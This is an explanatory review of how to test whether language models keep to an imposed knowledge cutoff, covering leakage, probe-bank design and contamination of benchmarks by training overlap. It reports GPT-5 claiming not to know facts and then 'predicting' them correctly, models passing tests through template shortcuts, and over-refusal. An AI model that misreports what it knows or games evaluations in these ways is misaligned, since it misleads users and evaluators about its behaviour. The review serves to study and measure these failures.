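# Held-Out Probe Banks for Testing Knowledge-Cutoff Behaviour in Language Models

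## What is knowledge-cutoff behaviour, and what counts as leakage?

A large language model learns from text collected up to some date, called its training cutoff, and its knowledge of the world thins out and ends around then. Knowledge-cutoff behaviour means answering as if that knowledge ended on a particular date, usually an earlier one chosen by a developer or user, called the imposed cutoff. Suppose a model trained on text from 2024 is told to answer as of 2018, and a user asks what year the Tokyo Olympics will take place. The right answer is 2020, the scheduled year, because nobody in 2018 knew that a pandemic would push the Games to 2021. If the model answers 2021 because its training text covered the postponement, that is leakage, which means using a fact learned in training that became public only after the imposed cutoff in an answer that should not depend on it.

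Much of the demand for this behaviour comes from forecasting. The best test of a forecaster is to ask about the future and wait, but this can take years. Backtesting is faster because researchers give the system only what was available at some past time, ask about events since then, and score the answers at once. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel et al., 2025) lists ways in which backtesting goes wrong, one of which is that the model already knows what happened. A model that recalls a 2021 share price from memory can appear to have predicted it. Historical simulation has the same problem. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei et al., 2026), a benchmark for reasoning under a cutoff, gives the example of a simulated Second World War whose agents may draw on knowledge from after 1945.

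The remaining use is more mundane and affects more people. A developer may prefer a chatbot to keep to a single cutoff date. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025), a post by a research institute that builds open models, points out that chatbots tell users how far their knowledge goes and that users rely on this. A model is hard to rely on if it names one date but discusses later events in one conversation and denies them in the next.

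### Three ways to make a model keep to a date

The simplest way to simulate an earlier cutoff is to ask the model to do it. In *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, the source of the Olympics example, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) told three models to behave as if their knowledge ended in a given year. The instruction worked on about 82.5% of questions that asked directly for a fact that had since changed, and on about 70% of questions about words that had since acquired a new meaning (before the video app, "TikTok" was the sound of a clock). It worked on about 19.2% of questions like the Olympics one, where the later event affects the answer only indirectly.

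Asai, Lin and colleagues (2026) improved results by changing the prompt's wording in *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?*. They had the model restate its cutoff in a sentence and recall some relevant dated facts before answering, which raised GPT-4o's success on the indirect questions from 50.5% to 66.4%. But the absolute figures deserve little weight. Gao and colleagues measured 14.4% success on these questions and Asai and colleagues measured 56.7%, even though both used the same model and basic instruction and counted any change of answer as success. The later study filtered the questions, which may explain part of the gap.

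The second way, cutoff training, builds the behaviour into the model through fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. It requires access to the model's internals, so outsiders cannot use it on a model they reach only through a company's servers. In *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that imitating good answers is the wrong thing to teach a model, because whether an answer is good depends on the cutoff. For example, "Elon Musk owns Twitter" is fine under a 2023 cutoff but is a leak under a 2021 one. They show the model a question, a cutoff and a candidate answer, and train it to write a critique that identifies any fact from after the cutoff and then give a verdict. On two versions of the open model Qwen2.5, average leakage fell by about 42 and 38 percentage points.

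The third way is to leave the later text out from the start. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, pretrained a model only on English text from 1700 to 1913. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) describes a model whose text stops at 1999, and *DatedGPT* (2026) describes a family of models with yearly cutoffs. These models are weaker because they have less text to learn from. Some later facts can also get in despite the cutoff. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model with a 1930 cutoff that could correctly name the US president of 1936. But a model trained this way mostly lacks the later facts, while a model given an instruction or cutoff training usually still has them and may reveal them.

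### Facts before and after the cutoff

Liu and colleagues give the definitions that the rest of the subject depends on. For a question $x$ and a cutoff $t_c$, the set $R_{\text{pre}}(x, t_c)$ holds the facts about $x$ that people could verify before the cutoff, and $R_{\text{post}}(x, t_c)$ holds those that became verifiable only afterwards. A fact is therefore dated by when somebody could first have checked it. For example, under a cutoff of 31 December 2021, a company's sales for December 2021 are a post-cutoff fact if they were published in February 2022, although the sales themselves came earlier. Ding and colleagues use nearly the same definitions and count the cutoff day itself as "before", which is the convenient choice.

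Now let $y^*$ be the ideal response, built only from pre-cutoff knowledge, and $\hat{y}$ the model's response. A valid response satisfies

$$P(\hat{y} \mid t \le t_c, R_{\text{pre}}(x, t_c)) = P(y^* \mid t \le t_c, R_{\text{pre}}(x, t_c)).$$

The model should give each possible answer as often as an ideal answerer with only the earlier facts would. Nobody can observe this directly, so the benchmark instead checks whether the answer matches anything in $R_{\text{post}}$. A single answer scores 1 if it matches and 0 if it doesn't. A longer answer's score is the share of its separate factual claims that fall in $R_{\text{post}}$. The leakage rate for a set of questions is the share of questions with any leakage.

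Liu and colleagues also distinguish three things that people often confuse. Memorisation means that the model has learned the later fact, which is necessary for leakage but not a fault in itself. Leakage means that the model's answer depends on that fact. Ex-ante reasoning means working only from the earlier facts, whether or not the conclusion turns out to be true.

A correct forecast is therefore not leakage. In December 2021, US Federal Reserve officials were projecting interest-rate rises for the next year, so a model with that month as its cutoff can sensibly and correctly predict that rates will rise in 2022. If it adds that they will rise by 4.25 percentage points, which hardly anyone expected but which did happen, memory is the better explanation. Leakage is defined by what the answer depends on, but the score measures only whether the answer matches the outcome. Liu and colleagues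 concede that their share-price test can mistake a very good forecast for a leak. A match is stronger evidence of leakage the harder it would have been for a model without the memory to reach the same answer.

### Why the stated training cutoff is a poor guide

A model cannot leak what it never learned, so a test must first establish what the model knows. The developer's stated training cutoff does not reliably separate what the model knows from what it doesn't. Paleka and colleagues warn against assuming that a model knows nothing after that date. Developers publish it to tell users where answers become unreliable, not to guarantee that the training data contains no later text. GPT-4o had a stated cutoff of October 2023 and, when asked when Joe Biden met Xi Jinping in 2023, replied that there was no public record of a meeting. When told that its cutoff was November 2023, it gave the correct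 date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing a November visit in October. The model's release date is a firm upper bound unless the developer later adds news to the standing instructions.

The first half of the assumption also fails. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the reported cutoff, which the developer announces, from the effective cutoff, which is the date of the version of a training source that best fits the model. Each source has its own effective cutoff. To find it for Wikipedia, Cheng and colleagues collected monthly versions of about 5,000 heavily edited articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity (how badly it predicts the text) on them. The month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff. RedPajamas, an open model whose training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, fitted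 the versions from mid-2019 best. Because the training data was public, Cheng and colleagues could trace this to two causes. Fresh web crawls contain many old pages, and the deduplication software had missed many near-identical copies. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in the training data came from before 2023.

Asking a model for its cutoff does not reliably establish the date either. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński et al., 2025) tested a range of models on 1,713 questions about dated news events and looked for the dates at which their scores dropped. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the cutoff was July 2024 according to OpenAI, September 2021 in the model's own answer, and September 2023 based on its scores. Claude Sonnet 4's scores dropped twice, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge of the period between.

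Newer models show smaller gaps between measured and official cutoffs. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) used monthly questions on financial news and defined the boundary as the month in which accuracy reaches its lower level. This boundary agreed with the official date for Gemini-3.8-Flash and two Claude Haiku models, but came two months after it for GPT-6-Astra and four months after it for GPT-5.6-Sol. Sol's accuracy starts to fall after November 2025 and reaches its lower level in June 2026, so its official date of 16 February 2026 falls during the decline.

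Llama-3.3-70B has a stated cutoff of December 2023. Pęzik and colleagues found that its scores on news questions dropped at February 2023 and again at September 2023. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that its accuracy on US financial figures fell to chance after mid-2021. Both findings can be right, since a model may well retain headlines better than exchange rates. In that case, no single date describes what the model knows, and a test for leakage of a particular fact has to start with a memorisation check, in which the tester asks the model for that fact with no imposed cutoff.

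### A worked example and five outcomes

Suppose a developer wants a model whose training text runs well past 2022 to behave as if its knowledge ended on 31 December 2021. The developer writes training examples about 250 later events, then tests whether the training worked using a bank of probes about 200 other events, such as Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in October 2022. A probe is one test prompt or scripted conversation, together with its imposed cutoff and scoring rule. The probe bank is held out, meaning that the developer does not use it to train the model, choose the training settings or revise the training examples.

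The simplest probe for that event is the question "Who owns Twitter?" Under the cutoff, the right answer is that Twitter is a publicly traded company owned by its shareholders. Nothing public at the end of 2021 pointed to Musk, whose stake was disclosed only in April 2022.

Answers to such probes fall into five groups.

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Leaked | The answer uses a remembered post-cutoff fact | "Elon Musk owns it." |
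| Correct for the earlier date | The answer is one that the facts available at the cutoff support | "It is a public company, owned by its shareholders." |
| Abstained | The model declines, and neither earlier knowledge nor the prompt contains the answer | Asked who will own Twitter at the end of 2022: "I can't know that." |
| Invented | The answer states something that was true neither at the cutoff nor later | "Microsoft bought it in 2019." |
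| Over-refused | The model declines, although the answer was known before the cutoff or the prompt supplies it | "I can't tell you who owns Twitter." |

Real answers do not always fit neatly into the table's categories. "Twitter is a public company, though Musk later bought it" is a leak, because a single post-cutoff claim is enough to make it one. "I can't discuss Musk's takeover, since it came after my cutoff" is phrased as a refusal but is also a leak, because it reveals the takeover. Calling the company "X" is a leak too, since the new name dates from 2023. A forecast should be grouped with the answers that are correct for the earlier date if the model worked it out from earlier facts, but a grader who sees only the text cannot always tell whether it did.

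The model gives no answer in two of the five outcomes, and only one of those is acceptable. Answering that the owner of Twitter cannot be determined leaks nothing but is still wrong, because anyone could have looked it up at the end of 2021. Liu and colleagues therefore count a response as valid only if it contains no leakage and reaches a minimum quality, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by never giving an answer.

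Even a proper abstention doesn't show that a model lacks the information. Li and colleagues gave GPT-6-Astra 1,800 four-option questions about financial facts from January to September 2026. When the model was allowed to abstain, it did so 96.4% of the time. When it had to choose an option, it was right 53.8% of the time, about twice the 25% expected by chance. Counting only abstentions would have suggested that the model had learned almost none of these facts. However, the test imposed no cutoff and some of the facts were probably too recent for the model, so some of the abstentions may have been ordinary caution.

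Qian and colleagues did impose a date. They told GPT-5 to answer as it would have at the end of the month before each fact, and had it choose a value and state whether it knew the outcome or was predicting it. The instruction cut its claims to know from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy only fell from 76% to 75%. For example, when told to answer as of the end of December 2020, it denied knowing Intel's closing share price for January 2021 and then "predicted" the correct value, 55.51. One correct choice among four options could be luck, but 82% of its predictions were right for the period its knowledge covered, compared with 39% for later periods. The test was hard because the prompts also told the model to answer from its own knowledge, and it could not decline to pick a value. Even so, the instruction changed what GPT-5 said about its knowledge but had almost no effect on whether it used that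 knowledge. A probe about Twitter therefore has to be scored on what the answer says about the owner, with no credit for merely saying that the model's knowledge ends in 2021.

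## How does overlap with training examples distort measured leakage?

A probe about the Twitter purchase can measure leakage only if the model learned about the purchase in pretraining, since otherwise it has nothing to leak. The developer must also have kept the purchase out of cutoff training, or a good answer may show only that the model memorized how to handle that one question.

People use "contamination" for both later knowledge and reused questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), a study of forecasting questions, uses "temporal contamination" for forecasts that benefit from later knowledge even though the model was told to ignore it. In work on benchmarks, contamination usually means that test questions, or something close to them, got into the training data. Calling the first "leakage" and the second "overlap" avoids confusion.

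For models trained only on old text, *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* uses a simpler rule, which requires the evaluation text to be statistically independent of all the training text. A leakage test can't use this rule, because a model that satisfied it would have no later facts to leak.

*TEMPO* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) met both conditions. It used reinforcement learning to make two Qwen models respect a cutoff while ranking shares, predicting athletes' salaries and forecasting court rulings. Every training and evaluation cutoff fell before March 2025, so both models could have seen the outcomes in pretraining, but no evaluation case appeared in cutoff training. For salaries, the models were trained on American football, baseball and ice hockey and tested on basketball. The share of claims that leaked fell from 2–13% with a prompt alone to 0.6–3.7% after training.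 On control cases from after February 2026, whose outcomes neither model could know, the same scoring still flagged up to 0.7% of claims, which roughly indicates its false-alarm rate. The drop in leakage is good evidence that the training generalised to new cases. But the tests kept the prompt format and date checker used in training, so they are weaker evidence about questions asked in another way.

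### How overlap hides leakage

Suppose the developer's 250 training events include the Twitter purchase, and one example pairs "Who owns Twitter?" with the answer that shareholders do. The model may learn a general rule about dates or only the answer to that question. A probe about the same event cannot show which it learned. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (2026) makes a similar distinction for unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge or behaviour from a model. It uses "untraining" for removing the influence of specific examples and "unlearning" for removing the whole behaviour those examples represent.

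A very narrow rule can score extremely well when the test resembles the training data. Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Position* using TOFU, a benchmark that requires a model to forget some invented authors and tests it on its training questions and variations of them. They wrote a filter that searched each question and answer for the authors' full names and replaced any match with a refusal. The filter succeeded on 99.7–100% of the questions about those authors, although the underlying model had forgotten nothing. It failed only on an item that gave just a surname. Similarly, a model that refused whenever "Musk" and "Twitter" appeared together would pass every overlapping probe about the purchase, but it would also refuse to discuss Musk's tweets from 2018.

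A model may also learn to respond to the prompt template instead of the question. Thaker and colleagues describe an unlearning method that relied on a classifier to separate hazardous questions from harmless ones. The test software put a line above every question naming its topic, and the harmless topics generally contained the word "college". The classifier learned to look for that word and sorted the questions perfectly. Without the added line, its accuracy was 37%, which is worse than guessing. Similarly, if every training prompt in a cutoff bank opens with the same sentence about the cutoff and every training answer abstains, the model may learn to abstain whenever it sees that sentence. It will then abstain on any probe that uses the template, even if the probe is about an event that was not in the training examples.

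In *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025), Ye, Zhang and Wu measured how much the form of a question affects unlearning results. One of the methods they tested trains a model on question-and-answer pairs to refuse questions about famous people. It cut the probability of the correct answer by 58% when questions took the trained form, by 34% when the model had to fill in a blank, and by 5% when questions were multiple-choice. A test that used only the trained form would have missed most of the surviving knowledge.

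Refusals also spread unevenly across subjects. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) describes training Llama to refuse questions that it had answered wrongly. The model then refused 82% of new questions of the same kind when the errors did not draw on what it associated with the subject, but only 33% when they did. The comparison with leakage is loose, because those answers were false, while a leaked answer is true but postdates the cutoff. Still, the result gives some reason to expect that refusals will spread less well to new questions about famous events, about which a model has many associations.

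Some developers try to prevent such shortcuts. *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) uses a pool of 100 refusal wordings so that the model does not settle on one. *RULE* (2025) trains refusals on two kinds of query and relies on reinforcement learning to extend them to paraphrases. But varying the refusals does not prevent shortcuts based on a repeated question template, and testing whether refusals extend to paraphrases requires new paraphrases.

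The effect on the measured rate is simple to calculate. Let $s$ be the share of probes that overlap with training, $L_{\text{overlap}}$ their leakage rate, and $L_{\text{new}}$ the rate on the rest. Then

$$L_{\text{measured}} = s\,L_{\text{overlap}} + (1-s)\,L_{\text{new}}.$$

Suppose 80 of the developer's 200 probes overlap with the training examples and leak 2% of the time, while the other 120 leak 20% of the time. The measured rate is $0.4 \times 2\% + 0.6 \times 20\% = 12.8\%$. The rate for events outside the training set is 20%, so the bank understates it by 7.2 percentage points. The error equals $s\,(L_{\text{new}} - L_{\text{overlap}})$, where $s$ is the share of probes that overlap, so it grows with the amount of overlap and with how well the model has memorised its training answers.

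This can change a decision. If the model leaked on 30% of probes before training, results from the full bank suggest that training removed more than half of the leakage, when it removed only a third on new events. A developer who knows which probes overlap can report the two rates separately. The formula doesn't help when the overlap goes unnoticed, or when the supposedly new probes share a template with the training examples, because then the 20% is also too low.

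### Do models learn facts that their training denies?

Overlap can also raise measured leakage, because training a model to withhold a fact often involves stating it. For example, Ding and colleagues train a model to write critiques that have to identify the later fact in a bad answer. *LUNE* (2025), an unlearning method, uses training sentences such as "The capital of France is not Paris". If the model learns the fact but not the denial, it can leak a fact it didn't know before training.

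Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested something close to this. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on tens of thousands of synthetic documents written as if a false claim were true, then asked the model about the claim. Some of the claims concerned events after the model's training cutoff, such as Indonesia withdrawing an application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. In one version, every document opened with a notice that it was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false. In another, the notice also pointed out which parts were false. The notices reduced belief in absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on belief in plausible ones. The model could identify the documents as false when asked directly, but it didn't apply this when learning from them.

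Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, found much the same with the smaller Qwen3-8B. The training documents described invented people and things, or made false claims, such as Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. Even when text before and after each document marked it as fictional, the model treated the content as fictional in only about 9% of its answers, averaged over four sets of claims. The average was about 15% without the markers, so they didn't help. Such a low figure as 9% probably overstates how much the model learned, because an answer also counted as belief if it just played along, for instance by making up opening hours for an invented dentist. But in the two longer training runs, belief grew as training went on.

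Penman also reports a finding by Mayne and colleagues, who named this effect "negation neglect". A model trained on examples of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden adopted the behaviour nearly as often as a model trained on the same examples without labels. Cutoff training that shows leaked answers and marks them as wrong could therefore teach the model to leak. But negation neglect can't be the only influence, since the critique training of Ding and colleagues did reduce leakage.

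The way the denial is presented seems to matter. In informal experiments by LessWrong user gabeorosan, a plain statement that a document was false had little effect, but naming a known fiction author or quoting an expert's rebuttal made the model believe the document significantly less. Slocum and colleagues found a stronger remedy, which was to train the model on chats whose opening instructions said the claims were false and told it to pretend they were true. Once they removed the instructions, the model no longer believed the claims.

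Cutoff training resembles that last experiment more than the others, since it usually consists of chats in which the model plays a part. It is also much smaller, and a few hundred examples may teach far less than 10,000 documents that all repeat one claim. But the later facts are true, and the model may have partly learned them in pretraining, so a brief mention could be enough to make them easier to recall. These experiments don't settle which effect is larger, but a developer can find out by comparing results on the memorisation check before and after cutoff training.

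The comparison matters because leakage depends on how much the model knows:

$$L_{\text{all}} = K \times L_{\text{known}},$$

where $K$ is the share of the bank's events that the model knows and $L_{\text{known}}$ is its leakage rate on those events. Suppose the model knows 100 of the 200 events and leaks 20% of what it knows. That makes 20 leaks, or 10% of all probes. Now suppose the training examples overlap so heavily with the bank that the model comes to know 180 of the events, and that it still leaks 20% of them. There are now 36 leaks, or 18% of all probes. Measured leakage has nearly doubled although the model is no worse at withholding what it knows.

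The extra leaks are real, and users who asked about the events mentioned in training would see them. But because the leaks reflect those events, they are weak evidence of how much the model leaks about the many later events that training left out. Training examples can have this effect even if they don't contain the bank's questions. An example about Twitter's change of name in 2023 may well mention who owned the company by then, which would reveal the answer to a bank question about its owner.

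Both kinds of overlap can occur in the same bank, with memorised refusals hiding some leaks and newly taught facts adding others. These errors could offset each other, so the measured rate could barely change even if both errors are large.

### Evidence from benchmark contamination

Ordinary benchmarks provide better evidence on overlap. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked for training items that match a test item in content but not in wording. They call such an item a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, and they call training on these duplicates soft contamination.

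The researchers searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open model from Ai2. Their sample covered 1% of the pretraining data and all of the later fine-tuning data, about 260 GB of text. They converted each passage and test item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compared the embeddings. For two programming benchmarks, a language model then judged passages from the closest 0.1%, up to 100 per test item from each of five datasets. On 190 pairs they had labelled by hand, the model identified at least 96% of full equivalents and wrongly accepted at most 5.5% of non-duplicates. It missed more of the partial matches, so the totals are probably too low.

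Every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, had at least one semantic duplicate, as did 76% of the competition problems in CodeForces. The search also found verbatim copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a collection of logic puzzles, in data used for reinforcement learning. The Olmo team has since fixed that error.

Standard filters would have caught few of the semantic duplicates. The best single method, the 50-character match that OpenAI used for GPT-4, removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs and 0.3% of the MBPP pairs. Combined, the methods removed 10.9% and 0.6%. Most of them look for shared strings, but two programs can do the same job with almost no lines in common.

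To test how duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on exact or semantic duplicates of one half, with worked solutions by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on both halves and on a related benchmark. The third benchmark, MuSR, consists of mystery stories that take several reasoning steps to solve. The table gives accuracy in per cent and includes one version of the semantic duplicates for each benchmark.

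| Benchmark | Fine-tuned on | Seen half | Unseen half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | Nothing | – | 66.0 | 28.3 |
| | Exact duplicates | 87.9 | 87.3 | 27.7 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 87.5 | 87.9 | 29.8 |
| ZebraLogic | Nothing | – | 36.9 | 50.1 |
| | Exact duplicates | 48.4 | 43.4 | 49.5 |
| | Semantic duplicates (paraphrased) | 39.2 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| MBPP | Nothing | – | 46.4 | 55.3 |
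| | Exact duplicates | 63.0 | 48.8 | 49.2 |
| | Semantic duplicates | 55.1 | 53.6 | 67.0 |

Training on half of the MuSR stories raised accuracy by over 20 points on the other half as well, but did not improve it on the related benchmark. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation, meaning that a model improves on the rest of a benchmark but not on similar tests. The related benchmark is a weak check here, though, because Olmo 3 scored close to chance on it throughout. On ZebraLogic, by contrast, semantic duplicates barely helped, and one heavily altered version made the model worse. On MBPP, semantic duplicates also improved accuracy on the related benchmark, which looks more like real learning.

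They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication, using the MBPP search to estimate that about 4 in 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, including four semantic duplicates for each of 125 MuSR stories. After ten passes through the data, accuracy on the 125 unseen stories was 10 to 11 points higher than for models trained without duplicates. For Olmo 3, part of the gap came from a drop in accuracy for the model trained without duplicates. Although each story had only four duplicates, together they made up 5% of the training data, so the models got a lot of practice on one kind of puzzle.

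It is unclear what the models learned from that practice. Fine-tuning on the corpus passages most similar to MuSR, none of which were duplicates, barely changed the scores, so Spiesberger and colleagues conclude that similarity of topic is not enough to change them. But they also report that the corpus contained nothing much like a MuSR story. The comparison therefore can't separate learning how to solve these stories from getting used to their format, and the second is the main concern for a probe bank.

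### What carries over to leakage rates

The findings on filters should also apply to probe banks. If text matching misses the overlap between two versions of a programming problem, it will also miss the overlap between a training example that asks who bought Twitter and a probe that asks who took Musk's company private in 2022. Checking for overlap therefore requires comparing the events and their sources as well as the wording.

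The results on unseen items also apply to leakage, with one complication. Improvement on the unseen half of a benchmark is suspect if it does not extend beyond that benchmark. Cutoff training is supposed to improve behaviour on events it never mentioned, so lower leakage on new events is the intended result. The generalisation is shallow, however, if leakage falls only on probes that resemble the training examples. Removing shared events would not rule this out if the same program wrote both the examples and the probes. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one. The equivalent for leakage is a second set of probes, written by other people in other formats.

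Overlap with training examples can make measured leakage too high or too low. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines the distortion of a benchmark score as the score minus what the model would get with contamination excluded, and is concerned with scores that are too high. For leakage, the same subtraction gives −7.2 points in the example with memorised refusals and +8 points in the example with newly taught facts. A developer who finds overlap therefore can't assume that the true leakage rate is higher than the measured one.

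The sizes of these effects, such as the 10 to 20 points found on MuSR, also do not show how far overlap will shift a leakage rate. Solving one programming problem can help with another that uses the same method, but knowing about one event usually does not help with questions about another. Learning who bought Twitter, for example, does not reveal who won the 2022 World Cup. Training on one event mostly affects answers about others through the habit of withholding and the cues that trigger it.

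Overlap may even have no effect. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites earlier work showing that a model can memorise a test item without the memory changing its answer. To measure the effect in a given case, a developer can randomly assign events to the training set or the bank before training starts, which Braun calls the only exact way to make two such sets comparable. After training, the developer asks the same kinds of question about both sets. Apart from chance, any difference between their leakage rates is due to training on the events themselves. This comparison won't reveal the effect of a shared template, which lowers both rates alike.

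## What must be new in a probe, and how is overlap checked?

Random assignment can keep the Twitter purchase out of cutoff training, but a probe about it may still closely resemble the training examples. It may open with the same sentence about the cutoff, require the same kind of answer or name the same people. Any of these similarities could help the model pass the probe without learning a general rule about dates.

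A developer can separate probes from training examples at seven levels. For each level, the middle column of the table gives a training example that overlaps with the probe "Who owns Twitter?" under the 2021 cutoff.

| Level | Overlapping training example | What the model could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Another question about Musk's purchase | A memorised response to this one event |
| Causally linked event | A question about Twitter's layoffs in November 2022, soon after the sale | Facts about the new owner that the example mentions or implies |
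| Person or organisation | A question about Tesla's share split in August 2022 | A habit of withholding whenever Musk or his companies come up |
| Source document | A question about another fact in the same news article | Details and wording that the example took from the article |
| Template | A question about a different event, after the same cutoff sentence | The sentence as a cue to abstain |
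| Question format | Any short question that asks for a name | A habit of abstaining on short questions of that kind |
| Writer | A question about a different event by the same person or model | The writer's habits, such as asking only about things that later changed |

Who writes the probes also matters, and is easy to overlook. If one language model writes both the training examples and the probes, and always asks about things that changed after the cutoff, the model being tested can do well by assuming every answer has changed. A second writer who works from the list of events without seeing the training examples will avoid at least some of these patterns.

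Checking only source documents can miss overlap, because a new article may cover an old event. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) studies models that continue training on newer web text. Its main test could not rule out that the models had read related articles about the same news, so the paper added a test using only pages published after the last training text. Five of the six models still improved. A leakage test can't use events that recent, because the model wouldn't know about them. But the developer can apply the same split by date to cutoff training alone, for example by training on events from 2022 and testing on events from 2023.

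A split by date can leave linked events on both sides, though. Twitter, for example, was sold in 2022 and renamed in 2023. It is also unclear where the links stop, since Twitter leads to Musk, Musk to Tesla, and Tesla to most of the car industry. *GONE* (Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong, 2026) offers one rule. It tests unlearning on facts from knowledge graphs, which are networks that link people, places and things. It pairs each fact that a model should forget with one that it should keep. The two answers must be more than three links apart, and the facts must be of different kinds. If the model should forget which award somebody won, the paired fact may be the person's birthplace but not another fact about the award.

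Three links is probably too strict for news, where countries and large companies connect almost everything. A more practical rule is to ignore these hubs and group events that share a cause or a narrow subject. Twitter's sale, layoffs and change of name then form one group, which goes entirely into training or entirely into the bank. Tesla's share split is a judgement call. The developer could leave it in training and label the Twitter probe as sharing a person with the training examples.

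### Why events must be split before any rewording

Developers often create more examples by rewording each question, changing the cutoff date or moving the cutoff sentence. If they pool all these variants and divide them at random, most events end up on both sides of the split.

If each event has 12 rewordings and 80% of all prompts go into training, each test prompt shares its event with 11 others, of which almost nine are in training on average. The chance that none of those 11 is in training is about $0.2^{11}$, or 2 in 100 million. The test would contain practically no new events, even though no prompt appears twice and a search for duplicate text finds nothing.

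The developer should therefore list the events, group the linked ones and assign each group at random to training or the bank before anyone writes a question. Every rewording then stays on the same side as its event. Training and the bank also need different templates. It is better to commission the bank's templates separately than to ask a language model to reword the training templates, because the results are likely to be very similar to the originals.

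### Varying the event and the template separately

Even a careful split gives only one leakage rate, which doesn't show what the model has learned. In a more informative two-by-two test, the developer asks about some events from training and some from the bank, using both a training template and a new one for each event.

In the running example, this could mean 200 of the 250 training events and the 200 events in the bank. Suppose the model knew all 400 events before cutoff training and leaked on 30% of probes in each template. The post-training leakage rates in the table are invented.

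| | Training template | New template |
|---|---|---|
| Training event | 2%: did the model learn its training examples? | 12%: does what it learned about these events survive a new template? |
| New event | 8%: does the behaviour extend to other events when the familiar cue is present? | 22%: does it extend to other events without that cue? |

Compared with the top-left cell, a new event adds 6 percentage points of leakage and a new template adds 10. Changing both adds 20, more than the sum of the two. A developer who tested new events only in the training template would report 8% leakage and conclude that training had removed nearly three quarters of it. For new events in a new template, training removed only about a quarter. Users write their own questions, so the bottom-right cell is the best estimate of the leakage they will see.

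With these numbers, the model depends heavily on the template, so the developer should train on more varied templates. If leakage were instead 3% for training events and 20% for new ones in both templates, the model would mostly have memorised how to handle particular events, and training on more varied events would help more.

The wording of a cutoff affects leakage even in an untrained model, as Ding and colleagues found, so all four cells also need a measurement from before training. If the new template had started at 38% instead of 30%, a final rate of 22% would be a drop of 16 points instead of 8.

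Question format and writer could be added as factors, but each would double the number of cells. The developer can avoid this by giving the new templates a new format and a new writer too. The bottom-right cell then differs from training at more levels, but the developer can no longer tell which change caused a difference in results.

### What published training experiments left shared

Ding and colleagues, who train models to critique answers for leaks, report a very large drop in leakage. One of their tasks asks for the date of an event, such as the July 2018 rescue of twelve boys and their football coach from a flooded cave in Thailand. The cutoff is 1, 14 or 30 days before the event. The prompt tells the model either to use only information from before the cutoff or to assume that today is the cutoff date, and this instruction comes before or after the question, which makes 3 × 2 × 2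 = 12 variants of each question. The training, validation and test sets all use the same kinds of variant.

Average leakage on this task for Qwen2.5-7B, the smaller of the two models tested, was 76.75% with no further training, 35.50% after ordinary fine-tuning on acceptable answers, and 0.75% after critique training.

It is unclear whether the test events were new. The appendix describes 9,072 prompts, 12 for each of 756 questions, divided 8:1:1 into training, validation and test sets. It doesn't state that the variants of a question stayed together. The main text describes the same rewording for every set, which suggests that Ding and colleagues divided the questions before rewording them. But the published percentages fit a test of 400 prompts, with 125, 122 and 153 at the three cutoffs, whereas complete sets of variants would give equal numbers at each. The 400 could still be a random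 sample from a larger test set that kept the variants together, since a tenth of 9,072 is about 907.

Training and test definitely overlapped at other levels. All the questions came from the benchmark by Liu and colleagues, and the main test used the same kinds of template as training. The sample templates all end by asking for a date in a fixed format, or "I don't know" if the model doesn't know. Every cutoff on this task falls before the event, so "I don't know" is never a leak, and a model that always gave this answer would score 0%. Ding and colleagues don't score the quality of these answers, since giving the correct date would be a leak. The 0.75% could therefore partly reflect a habit of replying "I don't know" to prompts of this form.

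There are two reasons to doubt that this habit explains everything. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same questions and templates but still left leakage at 35.50%, so overlap can't account for the whole difference between the two methods unless it helped critique training much more. Ding and colleagues also had the models write facts about Wikipedia topics, and scored them for accuracy as well as leakage. Critique training cut the share of leaked claims from 21.82% to 14.04% and raised the share supported by earlier facts from 61.67% to 66.24%. This is better evidence that the model learned something about dates, but the improvement is much smaller.

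Ding and colleagues also trained the model on one template for stating the cutoff and tested it on another, for example by moving the cutoff sentence from before the question to after it. Leakage on the date questions was 0–1.00% in the trained template and 1.00–4.48% in the other, so the behaviour did not depend on one exact cutoff sentence. But these templates differed only in how they stated the cutoff or where they placed it, and the sample templates all ask for a date or "I don't know". A conversational question with no such request would be a much harder test.

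#### New events in a familiar template

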